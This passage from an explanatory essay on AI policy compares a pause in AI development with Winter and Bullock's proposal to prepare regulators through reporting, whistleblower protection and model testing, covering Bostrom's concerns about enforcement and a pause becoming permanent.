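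A lasting pause would need inspectors, penalties and control over computers, and Bostrom warns that this could push the world towards totalitarian rule. If governments exempted their armed forces, the most capable AI would move into secret military projects. Supporters of a pause can answer that uncontrolled AI could also concentrate power in whichever company or government builds it first. They can also propose safeguards that reduce the danger from a pause, such as sharing inspections among several countries and limiting controls to the few sites that train the largest systems. But as training becomes cheaper, the controls would have to cover more computers, so these safeguards are more convincing for a pause of two years than for one of twenty.

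Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. Whoever is in charge when it is due to end may prefer to wait a little longer, and so may their successors. If humanity never gained the benefits of advanced AI, that could itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Setting a fixed end date and requiring a new agreement for any extension would help, but the safety work might take more or less time than planned. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule, which adjusts to evidence, avoids this problem but gives the regulator more discretion.

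### Preparing instead of slowing

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that AI can be made safer without slowing it down. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. Companies would report on their most advanced models, the law would protect employees who reveal dangers, and governments would hire more experts, test models and help companies guard against theft.

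In the delay calculation, this would reduce the step risk without adding years of other risk. If it works, it is better than a pause that achieves the same reduction, and it does not depend on foreign rivals also holding back. Winter and Bullock also argue that early rules go out of date quickly. A 2024 Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

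Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or abuse it, so they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They rely on elected bodies to supervise the regulators, and prefer measures that do little to help a government threaten its own citizens, such as safety tests.

People who favour a pause object instead that we could know about a danger and still not have time to remove it. Winter and Bullock accept that governments may need to step in if serious risks appear, and that building the necessary expertise takes years. They also think transformative AI could arrive within ten years. If it arrives in two, governments will not be ready, and slowing AI may be the only way to give them the time they need.
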